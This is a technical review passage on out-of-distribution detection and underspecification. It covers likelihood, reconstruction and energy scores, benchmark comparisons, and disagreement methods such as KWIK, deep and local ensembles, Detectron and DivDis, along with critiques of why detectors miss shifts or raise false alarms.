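A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs and needs no labels. Some generative models assign each input a probability density *p*(*x*), so −log *p*(*x*) can serve as a score for unfamiliarity. This score fits closely with the definition of extrapolation as prediction where data are sparse. In practice, raw likelihood depends heavily on low-level statistics and can be higher for OOD images than for ID ones.

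Reconstruction methods avoid calculating a density. They pass the input through a model that has learned to reproduce training examples, and use the error

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - r(x)\rVert,$$

where *r*(*x*) is the reconstruction. Suppose the training points lie along the line *y* = *x*, and the model reproduces any point as the nearest point on that line. It reconstructs (3, 3) perfectly, but it turns (3, −1) into (1, 1), an error of 2.83. It would also reconstruct (100, 100) perfectly, even if no training value exceeded 10. A small error therefore shows only that the input fits the pattern the model learned, which may extend well beyond the data. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, provide a more elaborate version. The detector adds noise to an image, has the model remove it, and compares the result with the original.

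Whether a classifier's features or a generative model gives better evidence depends on how the input has changed. Jaziri and colleagues point out that a few added black pixels can be obvious in the image but hardly affect a classifier's features, while adversarial changes are barely visible but affect the features strongly. Their detector, DISC, measures several kinds of difference at successive stages of a diffusion model's noise removal. It keeps these measurements as a list of numbers, which lets it also classify the type of shift. DISC matched or exceeded leading detectors at flagging OOD inputs.

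### Training with known outliers

If a developer can collect some OOD examples, training can increase the separation directly. Outlier Exposure does this by penalising confident predictions on a set of known outliers. Liu and colleagues instead add an energy penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\max\bigl(0,\,E(x_{\text{in}})-m_{\text{in}}\bigr)^2+\max\bigl(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x_{\text{out}})\bigr)^2,$$

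where *E* is the energy, *x*_in is an ID example, *x*_out is a known outlier, and *m*_in and *m*_out are limits that the developer chooses. Take limits of −10 and −3, and suppose that the ID example has the logits (8, 3) and the outlier has (5, 0). Each example then contributes a penalty of about 4. Further training pushes the first energy down towards −10 and the second up towards −3, which widens the gap between them from 3 to 7. Past those limits the penalty is zero.

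Across the six OOD sets, average FPR@95 fell from 33.0% with ordinary training and the energy score to 8.5% with Outlier Exposure and 3.3% with energy training. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, excluding any that appeared in the CIFAR datasets. A collection that broad probably includes images much like those in the test sets, so the result is good evidence that training can teach a network to recognise roughly foreseeable outliers, but weaker evidence about inputs that nobody thought to collect.

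### Does a good detector stay good?

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) provides a common test platform and reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Developers can rely on such rankings only if a detector's performance on the benchmark carries over to their own system. *SABRE* (2026) notes that researchers often assume it does.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested part of this assumption by running 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks. The networks shared an architecture and a training set, ImageNet, and differed only in how they were trained. The type of OOD data explained the most variation in AUROC, at 34%. The pairing of network and detector came next, at 21%, far more than either the network or the detector explained alone. SCALE, which rescales a network's internal activity before computing the energy, had the best average rank, but it depended on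 features of standard training that newer recipes change. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics from many layers, ranked second and was more consistent. Higher classification accuracy did not reliably improve detection, and average AUROC declined slightly above the standard network's accuracy of about 76%.

The study's results also help in choosing whether to detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions, a choice that benchmarks tend to obscure. MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.85, while GRAM scored 0.50, no better than chance. But GRAM was better at distinguishing OOD images from familiar images that the classifier had got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.68 for MSP. MSP therefore raises many of its false alarms on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Those alarms may be useful to someone who wants to discard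 errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, but they are a nuisance to someone looking for new kinds of input.

### Different detectors for different networks

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026), first released in November 2025, also varied the architecture. It tested 22 scores on two kinds of image classifier. One was a convolutional network, VGG-13, trained from scratch by three different methods. The other was a vision transformer, pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned. Both were trained on four small or medium-sized datasets, with five random seeds per combination of architecture and training method.

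The two researchers sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups using CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in a common space. Their main measure, AUGRC, is based on the share of all inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong. If a system accepts 80 of 100 inputs and is wrong on 4 of those, the share is 4%. AUGRC averages this share over all thresholds, so lower is better. In the OOD tests they used only ID images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so flagging ordinary mistakes did not improve a score's result. They then looked for the highest-ranked scores, treating statistically indistinguishable ones as tied.

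| Task | Convolutional network | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions on ID data | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle OOD | Class-Typical Matching, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error of features |
| Far OOD | Class-Typical Matching, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

Class-Typical Matching compares an input's features with those typical of a class, fDBD uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide combines nearest neighbours with the logits. Residual and ViM measure the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. pNML is computed from the network's outputs.

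The geometry of the features may explain why the columns differ. In the convolutional networks, the average features of each class lined up closely with the final layer's weights for that class. Comparisons with typical features work well when the two are aligned, and they were much less aligned in the transformers. Across all four training set-ups, networks with similar geometry tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

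Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this association to choose detectors for a new convolutional network, ResNet-18, without any OOD data for it. Their predictor produced one shortlist of about eight scores per model, and they measured its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best score for each test. Average regret was 0.93, 0.88 and 0.50 AUGRC points on near, middle and far data, compared with 2.08, 3.56 and 2.57 for always using Class-Typical Matching, the best single choice. Much of this gain came from allowing eight scores instead of one, since random shortlists of the same size had regrets of 1.46, 1.38 and 1.43. A developer would still have to pick from the eight. On fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists did about as well as the predictor's.

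### The current leaders

Versions of Mahalanobis distance currently have the best record on ImageNet. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's additional ImageNet tests, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, though it rarely reached the top group on their smaller datasets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors with eight supervised classifiers, including several recent large ones. Mahalanobis++ or its relative variant had the lowest FPR@95 on six of the eight, though often by a small margin.

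Rozumnyi and colleagues' benchmark is unusually hard because its OOD images come from ImageNet itself. They found 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Most benchmarks take OOD images from other collections, and a detector can exploit differences in how people gathered or photographed them. The best combination of classifier and detector had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. In the earlier stream of 10,000 inputs with 100 OOD cases, it would catch about 36 of them, and only 7% of the inputs it flagged would be OOD. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best detector after seeing the results.

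On 14 other OOD sets, the best detector for one of these classifiers had an FPR@95 between 1.2% and 48.2%, compared with 65.0% on the new images. Some form of Mahalanobis distance performed best on seven of the 14. A detector's reported quality thus depends heavily on where the benchmark's OOD images came from.

Knowing the likely outliers helped more than using a better distance. Models like CLIP classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, so a developer can add names of things outside the classes and flag images that match those better. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for about 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. Adding these names reduced FPR@95, averaged over eight such models, from 77.8% with the best ordinary score to 58.6%. Adding the true names of the objects in the OOD images reduced it to 13.8%. The models' features evidently contained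 most of the information needed to separate the images, but using it required knowing what to look for, which a developer doesn't know when an input is truly unexpected.

Results outside image recognition can be much worse. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on predictions of materials' properties in 264 settings. Every detector that had no labelled OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Distance-based detectors scored highest most often, but the best of them in each setting averaged only 0.553. Some of these low scores may be harmless, since Li and colleagues found that many materials held out of training closely resemble the training data, and a detector shouldn't flag those. But *MOOD* also measured how well the scores identified predictions to withhold, and the detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between withholding predictions at random and withholding exactly the right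 ones.

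## How can disagreement between models show that the data do not settle the answer?

Most of the detectors described so far measure how unusual an input is. The chlorine compounds and the moved coin in CoinRun showed that this is not the same as measuring whether the training data settle its answer. A more direct test is to find several models that fit the training data equally well and compare their predictions. If the models disagree, the data do not settle the answer. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models with the same biases can agree on a wrong answer.

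### Predicting only when every hypothesis agrees

In the ideal version, a learner starts with a list of every rule that might be true. It crosses off each rule that conflicts with a training example, and it makes a prediction only when all the remaining rules agree. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) calls this the unanimity principle. If the true rule is on the list and the examples are labelled correctly, the true rule is never crossed off, so every prediction the learner makes is correct. It also answers as often as any error-free learner with the same list could, because wherever two remaining rules differ, either might be true and any guess risks an error.

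Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, built a framework called KWIK around this idea. The learner receives inputs one at a time. For each, it must either predict the answer to within a tolerance ε or output ⊥, which means "I don't know". After a ⊥, it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of ⊥s must also stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee does not require later inputs to resemble earlier ones.

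With a finite list of rules and no noise, a learner can meet these conditions by crossing off each rule that an observed answer contradicts. It outputs ⊥ only when at least two remaining rules disagree, so the answer it then sees removes at least one of them. A list of |H| rules therefore produces at most |H| − 1 ⊥s. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has one patron who starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner outputs ⊥ on at most 89 evenings and predicts the rest correctly, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

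A KWIK learner can also make predictions about inputs unlike any it has seen. Suppose the cost of using a road is a weighted sum of three known attributes, and a traveller does not know the weights. She has paid 3 for a road with attributes (1, 1, 1) and 1 for a road with (1, 0, 0). A new road with (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, because its attributes are the first road's minus the second's. The cost of a road with (0, 0, 1) could be anything. Ordinary regression might fit the weights (1, 1, 1) and predict a cost of 1 for that road, when the true cost in the paper's example is 0.

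A learner that must never be wrong may have to answer ⊥ ("I don't know") a very large number of times. Suppose inputs have *n* yes-or-no attributes, and the label is "yes" only when an unknown subset of them are all "yes". A learner that may guess can find the subset with at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) ⊥s. For *n* = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million ⊥s. Noise increases the number of ⊥s needed. By the paper's bound, learning a single unknown probability to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 185 observations.

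### Inductive ambiguity

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes much the same task and calls it inductive ambiguity identification. The goal is to build systems that detect when the training data leave a classification highly underdetermined, and refer only those cases to a person.

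An old parable about a network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones illustrates how data can fail to settle the answer. Every Soviet tank in the training photographs stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A system that could identify ambiguity would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told a similar story about his own laboratory, where a classifier of bugs on microscope slides had relied on the size of the bubbles in the slides.

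KWIK handles this case well if its list contains both a tank rule and a brightness rule. The two rules disagree about a sunny photograph of an American tank, so KWIK outputs ⊥ ("I don't know"). But Taylor and colleagues pointed out that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of rules, such as short lists or linear rules with few dimensions. The true rule must also be in the set. A 2011 extension relaxes that requirement, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

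Taylor explored a weaker requirement in a talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). Let *Q* be the probabilities that a system initially gives to the possible rules, and *P* the unknown probabilities it should have used. She assumed that *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f*, so the system never underrates a rule by more than a factor of *k*. Early results were promising, but only for some kinds of learning.

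*Reliable prediction* warns that if a learner asks people about the most ambiguous inputs, its questions may be "weird" instead of informative. In the tank case, it might generate blank rectangles of medium brightness. Labeling them "not a tank" would do little to show which rule the learner was meant to learn from the photographs.

Taylor's proposal for conservative classifiers, which *Ambiguity Detection* cites as earlier work on the problem, needs no list of rules. It assumes that relying on the classifier has an average cost of at most 1 on the training distribution. The cost at any particular input is unknown. An input that makes up a thousandth of the training distribution could therefore have a cost of 1,000, and this would do great harm if the input became common after deployment. To keep the worst-case expected cost of relying on the classifier down to *d*, the system should use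 it at an input *x* with probability

$$\pi(x)=\min\left(1,\ d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right),$$

where *p*_test is a forecast of the inputs it will meet. If *d* is 2, the system answers only one time in five when an input is ten times as common in deployment as in training. The designer chooses *d* by weighing this cost against the cost of abstaining. The rule needs good estimates of both densities, which are hard to get for images. It also responds to rarity and not to ambiguity, so it would abstain on tanks photographed with a new camera even if every plausible rule classified them alike.

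*Ambiguity Detection* suggests penalising a classifier for the share of the input space that it assigns to known classes. The post reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that nobody can sample the space of possible images well enough to measure this share directly. It also wrongly criticises KWIK for assuming that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, when KWIK allows adversarial inputs.

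### A cow on sand

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example in which every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that used the animal and one that used the background would both be perfect on the training data. The invented numbers below illustrate what ordinary training does with this ambiguity.

Let the first feature be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the second be 3 for grass and −3 for sand. The background has the larger numbers because it fills more of the picture. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Its targets are 1 for cows and −1 for camels. Any weights with *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1 fit every training image exactly.

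| Model | Weights | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the animal | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Uses only the background | (0, 1/3) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ordinary training from near zero | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −1 | −0.8 |

The training data do not settle whether a cow on sand should be labeled "cow" or "camel", but a model trained in the ordinary way labels it "camel". Every training input is a multiple of (1, 3), so gradient descent moves the weights only along that direction. If the weights start near zero, they end near (0.1, 0.3), and the model relies mostly on the background.

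### Deep ensembles

The simplest way to look for disagreement is to train the same network several times. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced this as a way to estimate a network's uncertainty. Each member of a deep ensemble has its own random starting weights and sees the training examples in its own random order. The average of the members' predictions is the ensemble's prediction, and their spread is a warning signal. For *M* classifiers that output probabilities *p*₁, …, *p_M*, with average *p̄*, a common measure of disagreement is the mutual information

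$$D(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),$$

where *H* is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even split. If five networks all give a cow a probability of 60%, *D* is zero, because they agree that the case is uncertain. If three are certain of "cow" and two of "camel", the average is still 60%, but *D* is 0.67. Only the second result suggests that the data fit several rules.

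*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large comparison in which deep ensembles generally gave the best uncertainty estimates, although every method's estimates got worse as the distribution shift increased.

However, random starts provide only limited variety. Suppose many copies of the cow model start with random weights whose standard deviation is 0.01. Their predictions for a cow on sand average −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so practically every copy predicts "camel". Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in a small experiment with three input features, where independently trained networks all used the features roughly equally. Networks tend to rely on simple or prominent features, and every member of an ensemble shares that tendency.

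Real ensembles can also agree too closely where data are missing. Madras and colleagues trained twenty networks on the noisy sine curve described earlier. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of the data and less in the gap between 0 and 1, although they had no training examples there either.

### Local ensembles

Training many networks is expensive, so Madras and colleagues developed a way to estimate the disagreement from a single trained one. Near the end of training, the loss is like a valley in the space of the network's weights. Changing the weights in a steep direction raises the loss quickly, but changing them in a flat direction hardly affects it. The models reachable along the flat directions fit the training data almost equally well, and they form a "local ensemble". The method measures how much their predictions for a new input *x* would vary:

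$$\mathcal{E}_m(x)=\lVert U_m^{\top} g(x)\rVert_2 .$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the prediction, which is how much the prediction changes when each weight changes slightly. The columns of *U_m* are the flat directions, which are the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In practice, the software finds the *m* steepest directions and removes the part of *g*(*x*) that lies along them. Randomly shifting the weights along the flat directions would give predictions whose standard deviation is, to a first approximation, proportional to the score.

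In the cow model, the only flat direction is (3, −1)/√10. The gradient for any input is the input itself, so a cow on grass, (1, 3), scores zero, while a cow on sand, (1, −3), scores 1.90. The local ensemble therefore detects an ambiguity that random restarts almost completely missed.

On four small tabular datasets, the score's correlation with the actual spread of predictions across twenty trained networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. In another test, much like the cow example, the researchers added features that were exact combinations of existing ones in the training data, then broke that relation in some of the test data. Local ensembles detected the altered inputs better than nearest-neighbour distances did.

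Photographs were much harder. The team chose a label and a second attribute from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and kept only training images in which the two matched. In one test, every man in the training images wore glasses and no woman did. The networks then misclassified 1–6% of the matching test images and 90–98% of the mismatched ones, so they had evidently learned the wrong attribute. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the mismatched images.

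| Label and hidden attribute | Low confidence | Local ensemble, loss version | Local ensemble, prediction version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Male, hat | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The loss version uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the prediction, and takes the lowest score over the possible labels. It was only slightly better than the network's own confidence when the label was "male", and neither worked when the label was "attractive". One likely reason is that the method explores only solutions close to the one the network reached. A network that recognises faces and ignores glasses may have very different weights from that one. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that local ensembles cannot fully replace separately trained networks, which can reach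 distinct solutions.

### Training models to disagree

Another method, Detectron, by Ginsberg and colleagues, searches for disagreement deliberately. It takes a deployed classifier *f* and a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs, then trains a second classifier *g* to stay correct on the training data but disagree with *f* on the new batch. If *g* can do both, the training data do not determine the answers for that batch.

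For *N* classes, the loss that rewards disagreement is

$$\tilde\ell(g(x),f(x))=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log g_c(x),$$

where *g_c*(*x*) is the probability that *g* gives to class *c*. This loss is low when *g* spreads its probability over the classes that *f* did not choose. With *D* as the training set and *U* as the new batch, *g* minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D\cup U|}\left(\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(g(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{x\in U}\tilde\ell(g(x),f(x))\right).$$

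The researchers set λ to 1/(|*U*| + 1), which gives the training data priority. For a batch of ten, λ is 1/11, so contradicting *f* on the whole batch counts only 10/11 as much as getting one more training example right.

A flexible model can learn to contradict *f* on some familiar inputs too, so Detectron needs a baseline. It trains up to five models in turn, each to disagree with *f* on the inputs where all the earlier ones still agree with it, and records the fraction of the new batch on which at least one model disagrees. It then repeats this on many batches of held-out familiar inputs. If the fraction for the new batch is higher than in 95% of the familiar batches, the test reports a harmful shift.

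With only ten inputs from a new hospital, this test detected the change 97% of the time on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer. The best competing method detected it 42% of the time, and disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble 10%. With records from ten patients, a version of Detectron that uses entropy instead of the disagreement rate detected a shift in heart-disease data 45% of the time, against at most 15% for the other methods. The advantage was small, 37% against 33%, on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. These results are for batches, so they do not show how reliably Detectron could flag a single patient. However, the inputs on which the models contradicted *f* early tended to be ones that *f* had got wrong. Other methods use agreement between models to estimate accuracy in a new domain.

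Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses disagreement to find the alternative rules themselves. One network computes features that several output layers, or "heads", share. Each head learns the training labels, and a penalty discourages the heads from making related predictions on unlabelled inputs from the new domain. If *h_i* is the *i*-th head, training minimises

$$\sum_i C(h_i)+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}I(h_i,h_j)+\beta\sum_i B(h_i),$$

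where α and β set how much the two penalties count. The first term is the usual classification loss on labelled data. The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when knowing one prediction gives no information about the other. The last term stops a head from giving every new input the same label.

Suppose the unlabelled images contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, their predictions have a mutual information of zero. If both heads use the background, it is 0.69 nats. It is also 0.69 nats if the heads always make opposite predictions, because they still depend on the same feature. This is why the researchers preferred penalising mutual information to simply rewarding disagreement.

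After training, a person labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, in which all the training waterbirds appeared over water and all the landbirds over land. On the worst combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Using the extra labels to choose a member of an ordinary ensemble raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so the gain came mainly from finding a different rule. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy at an unseen hospital, compared with 86.7% for the next best method that used unlabelled data.

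The method depends heavily on the unlabelled images. If 90% of them still showed the usual pairing of animal and background, the two correct heads would have a mutual information of 0.37. A head could then reduce the penalty by switching to some irrelevant feature. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and a related method and found that each did best with a particular mix of unlabelled data and could do much worse with others. Training more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

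### Too little disagreement and too much

All these methods can fail if the models are too alike, because the models can all agree and still be wrong. For example, every member of an ordinary ensemble of skin-lesion classifiers would probably rely on surgical ink, so they would all call an unmarked cancer harmless.

If any function is allowed, functions that fit the training data will disagree about every new input, because they can give any answer there. Li, Littman and Walsh describe a KWIK learner that makes no assumption about the rule. It memorises the answers it has seen and outputs ⊥ for everything else, so it never generalises. Detectron can approach the same extreme. When the researchers trained its disagreeing models for too long, the models contradicted *f* on nearly all inputs, familiar or new, so disagreement no longer indicated a shift. Training therefore stops early if accuracy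 on familiar data falls too far. The researchers also warn that Detectron can miss harmful shifts if the original model comes from an underspecified class.

Whether models disagree depends on which models a developer is willing to consider. Unanimous predictions are good evidence that the data settle the answer only if the models could realistically have disagreed.

Recent work shows that ensembles whose members share weights can easily lose the disagreement that would reveal an unsettled answer. BatchEnsemble saves memory by giving its members one shared set of weights, which each member rescales slightly. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested it with four members on handwritten digits and found that their weights were almost identical and their predictions barely differed, even on OOD data. Separately trained networks disagreed substantially. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking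 Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a similar collapse when several heads share a frozen feature extractor, and adds a loss that rewards the heads for disagreeing away from clean, familiar inputs. Full ensembles can also have too little disagreement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that approximate engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

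Developers can also choose where to force disagreement. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses "repulsive locations", which are points near the edge of the training data. At these points, the loss for each model *f_i* includes the penalty

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal X'|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f_i(x)-g(x)\rVert^2}{2\delta^2}\right),$$

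where 𝒳′ is the set of repulsive locations, *g* is a reference model and δ sets how far apart the predictions should be. With δ = 1, identical predictions have a penalty of 1, and predictions that differ by 2 have a penalty of 0.14. The intention is for the disagreement to spread outwards into unfamiliar regions. But this makes the models disagree even where a sound assumption would settle the answer, as it did for the road with attributes (0, 1, 1). The resulting warning is therefore closer to a measure of distance from the data than to a test for ambiguity.

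Simple models can be compared without random restarts or artificial penalties. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) links underspecification to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform about equally well on the same data. *REALITrees* (2026) lists all the decision trees that perform well enough on the labelled data and uses their disagreements to decide which examples a person should label next. This is close to the original ideal of keeping every rule consistent with the data, except that it tolerates some error. Making such a list is impractical for large neural networks, and even a complete list of trees leaves out any rule that those trees cannot express.

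## Why do detectors miss extrapolation or raise false alarms?

Detectors fail partly because they measure quantities that are only loosely related to where an input came from. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that changing the score cannot fix this. A detector built on a classifier measures how unusual an input's features are, or how uncertain the classifier is about the label. It can therefore miss an input from a new source if the features are ordinary and the classifier is confident, and raise a false alarm on an ordinary input if the classifier is uncertain.

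### Differences that a classifier never learns

A classifier's training loss depends only on how well it separates its own classes from one another, so the network may never learn how those classes differ from everything else. Li and colleagues trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A network that never has to separate cats from dogs can presumably recognise a cat by its fur and legs, which dogs have too.

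To measure this overlap in larger models, the researchers trained a linear classifier, an "oracle", on labelled ID and OOD features. A real detector has no such labels. They tested four ImageNet models (two convolutional networks and two vision transformers) on three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD (photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes), iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD features.

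Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall, 1 minus its AUROC, an irreducible error, since no detector can recover information that the features lack. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a linear oracle is limited to a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more of the inputs. But a detector trained without OOD examples would be unlikely to find that curved boundary.

### Too many irrelevant features

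The oracle also did much better than the usual detectors, so the features often contain useful information that these detectors don't use. Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, and most of those deviations don't help detect the shift.

For example, suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only by a shift of 5 in one feature. The shift adds 25 to the average squared distance. With 10 features, the squared distance of ID inputs has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the shift is easy to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.99. With 512 features, the standard deviation is 32, and the AUROC falls to about 0.7 because random variation in the other 511 features obscures the shift.

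Li and colleagues estimated how much this worsens detection in practice. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They then computed Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best detection. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

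Developers can't use this method on unknown inputs, because choosing the directions requires the OOD data. They also can't choose the directions once and reuse them. For one transformer, the 32 leading directions for ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to discount uninformative directions using only ID data, but with the transformers they gave little or no improvement over plain Mahalanobis distance.

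### An uncertain label is not an unfamiliar source

Scores based on logits can also fail because they measure uncertainty about which training class is correct, and this uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, but each has only one official label. A photograph of a desk might reasonably be labelled "monitor" or "keyboard", so a good classifier should be uncertain about it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and confirmed that models were much less certain about them than about other ID images. Logit-based scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

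Detectors also often miss extrapolation. A network trained to separate cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. ImageNet models were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, so detection of these pictures was close to chance. Across 14 models and the three OOD sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and energy and two other logit-based scores also averaged over 60%.

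A language model that predicted whether one sentence follows from another did even worse. When the sentences came from image captions instead of its usual mixture of genres, its FPR@95 was 95% or 96%, which is what random guessing gives. That failure may be harmless, because the task had not changed and captions don't need to be flagged if the model handles them well.

### Outlier exposure, ensembles and scale

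Several methods aim to overcome these limits, and Li and colleagues argue that none of them removes the underlying problem.

Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about known outliers, improved detection of most new classes in a CIFAR-10 experiment, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, and lowered it by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or newly collected images of familiar classes. A classifier trained to be uncertain about a broad range of unusual images can also become uncertain about an unusual image of a cat.

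Adding an explicit "anything else" class has a similar weakness. The team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

They object that ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about which model is right, and that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited ID data, a Bayesian model would have no such uncertainty for any input, including OOD inputs. To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian final layer to fixed image features for three classes. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary model.

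This objection holds when more data would determine the parameters, as in a single linear layer with fixed features, but it doesn't apply to every kind of ambiguity. In the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal rule and the background rule would fit a million more such photographs equally well, so an ensemble containing both rules would still disagree about a cow on sand. The objection is stronger for new classes, because two models that have learned different but correct rules for airplanes, dogs and trucks may still agree that a horse is a dog.

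Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, and detection generally improves, but progress on ImageNet-OOD was slow. Even the largest model in the comparison, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data with a method called DINOv2, had an oracle shortfall of more than 5%, and the best detector remained well below the oracle. Some of the apparent progress came from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures. Detection improved sharply in models pretrained on that collection because they had already seen the "unknown" classes.

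### Independent tests of the critique

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds directly to the paper and reports the same gap in other data. It compares a linear classifier given OOD labels with detectors given none, in 19 settings covering images, text and scanned documents. The labelled classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector closed the gap. The title overstates some of the results, because Mahalanobis distance did detect four types of document withheld from training, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94. The gap was much wider for a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the labelled classifier scored 0.88 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

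Balachandran also found that a badly constructed benchmark can make a detector appear to fail. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 at separating office memos from other documents, far worse than guessing. The memos were labelled OOD, but the classifier's training data and the detector's reference examples of familiar documents both included memos, so the detector was right to rank them as familiar. When he retrained the classifier and refitted the detector without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

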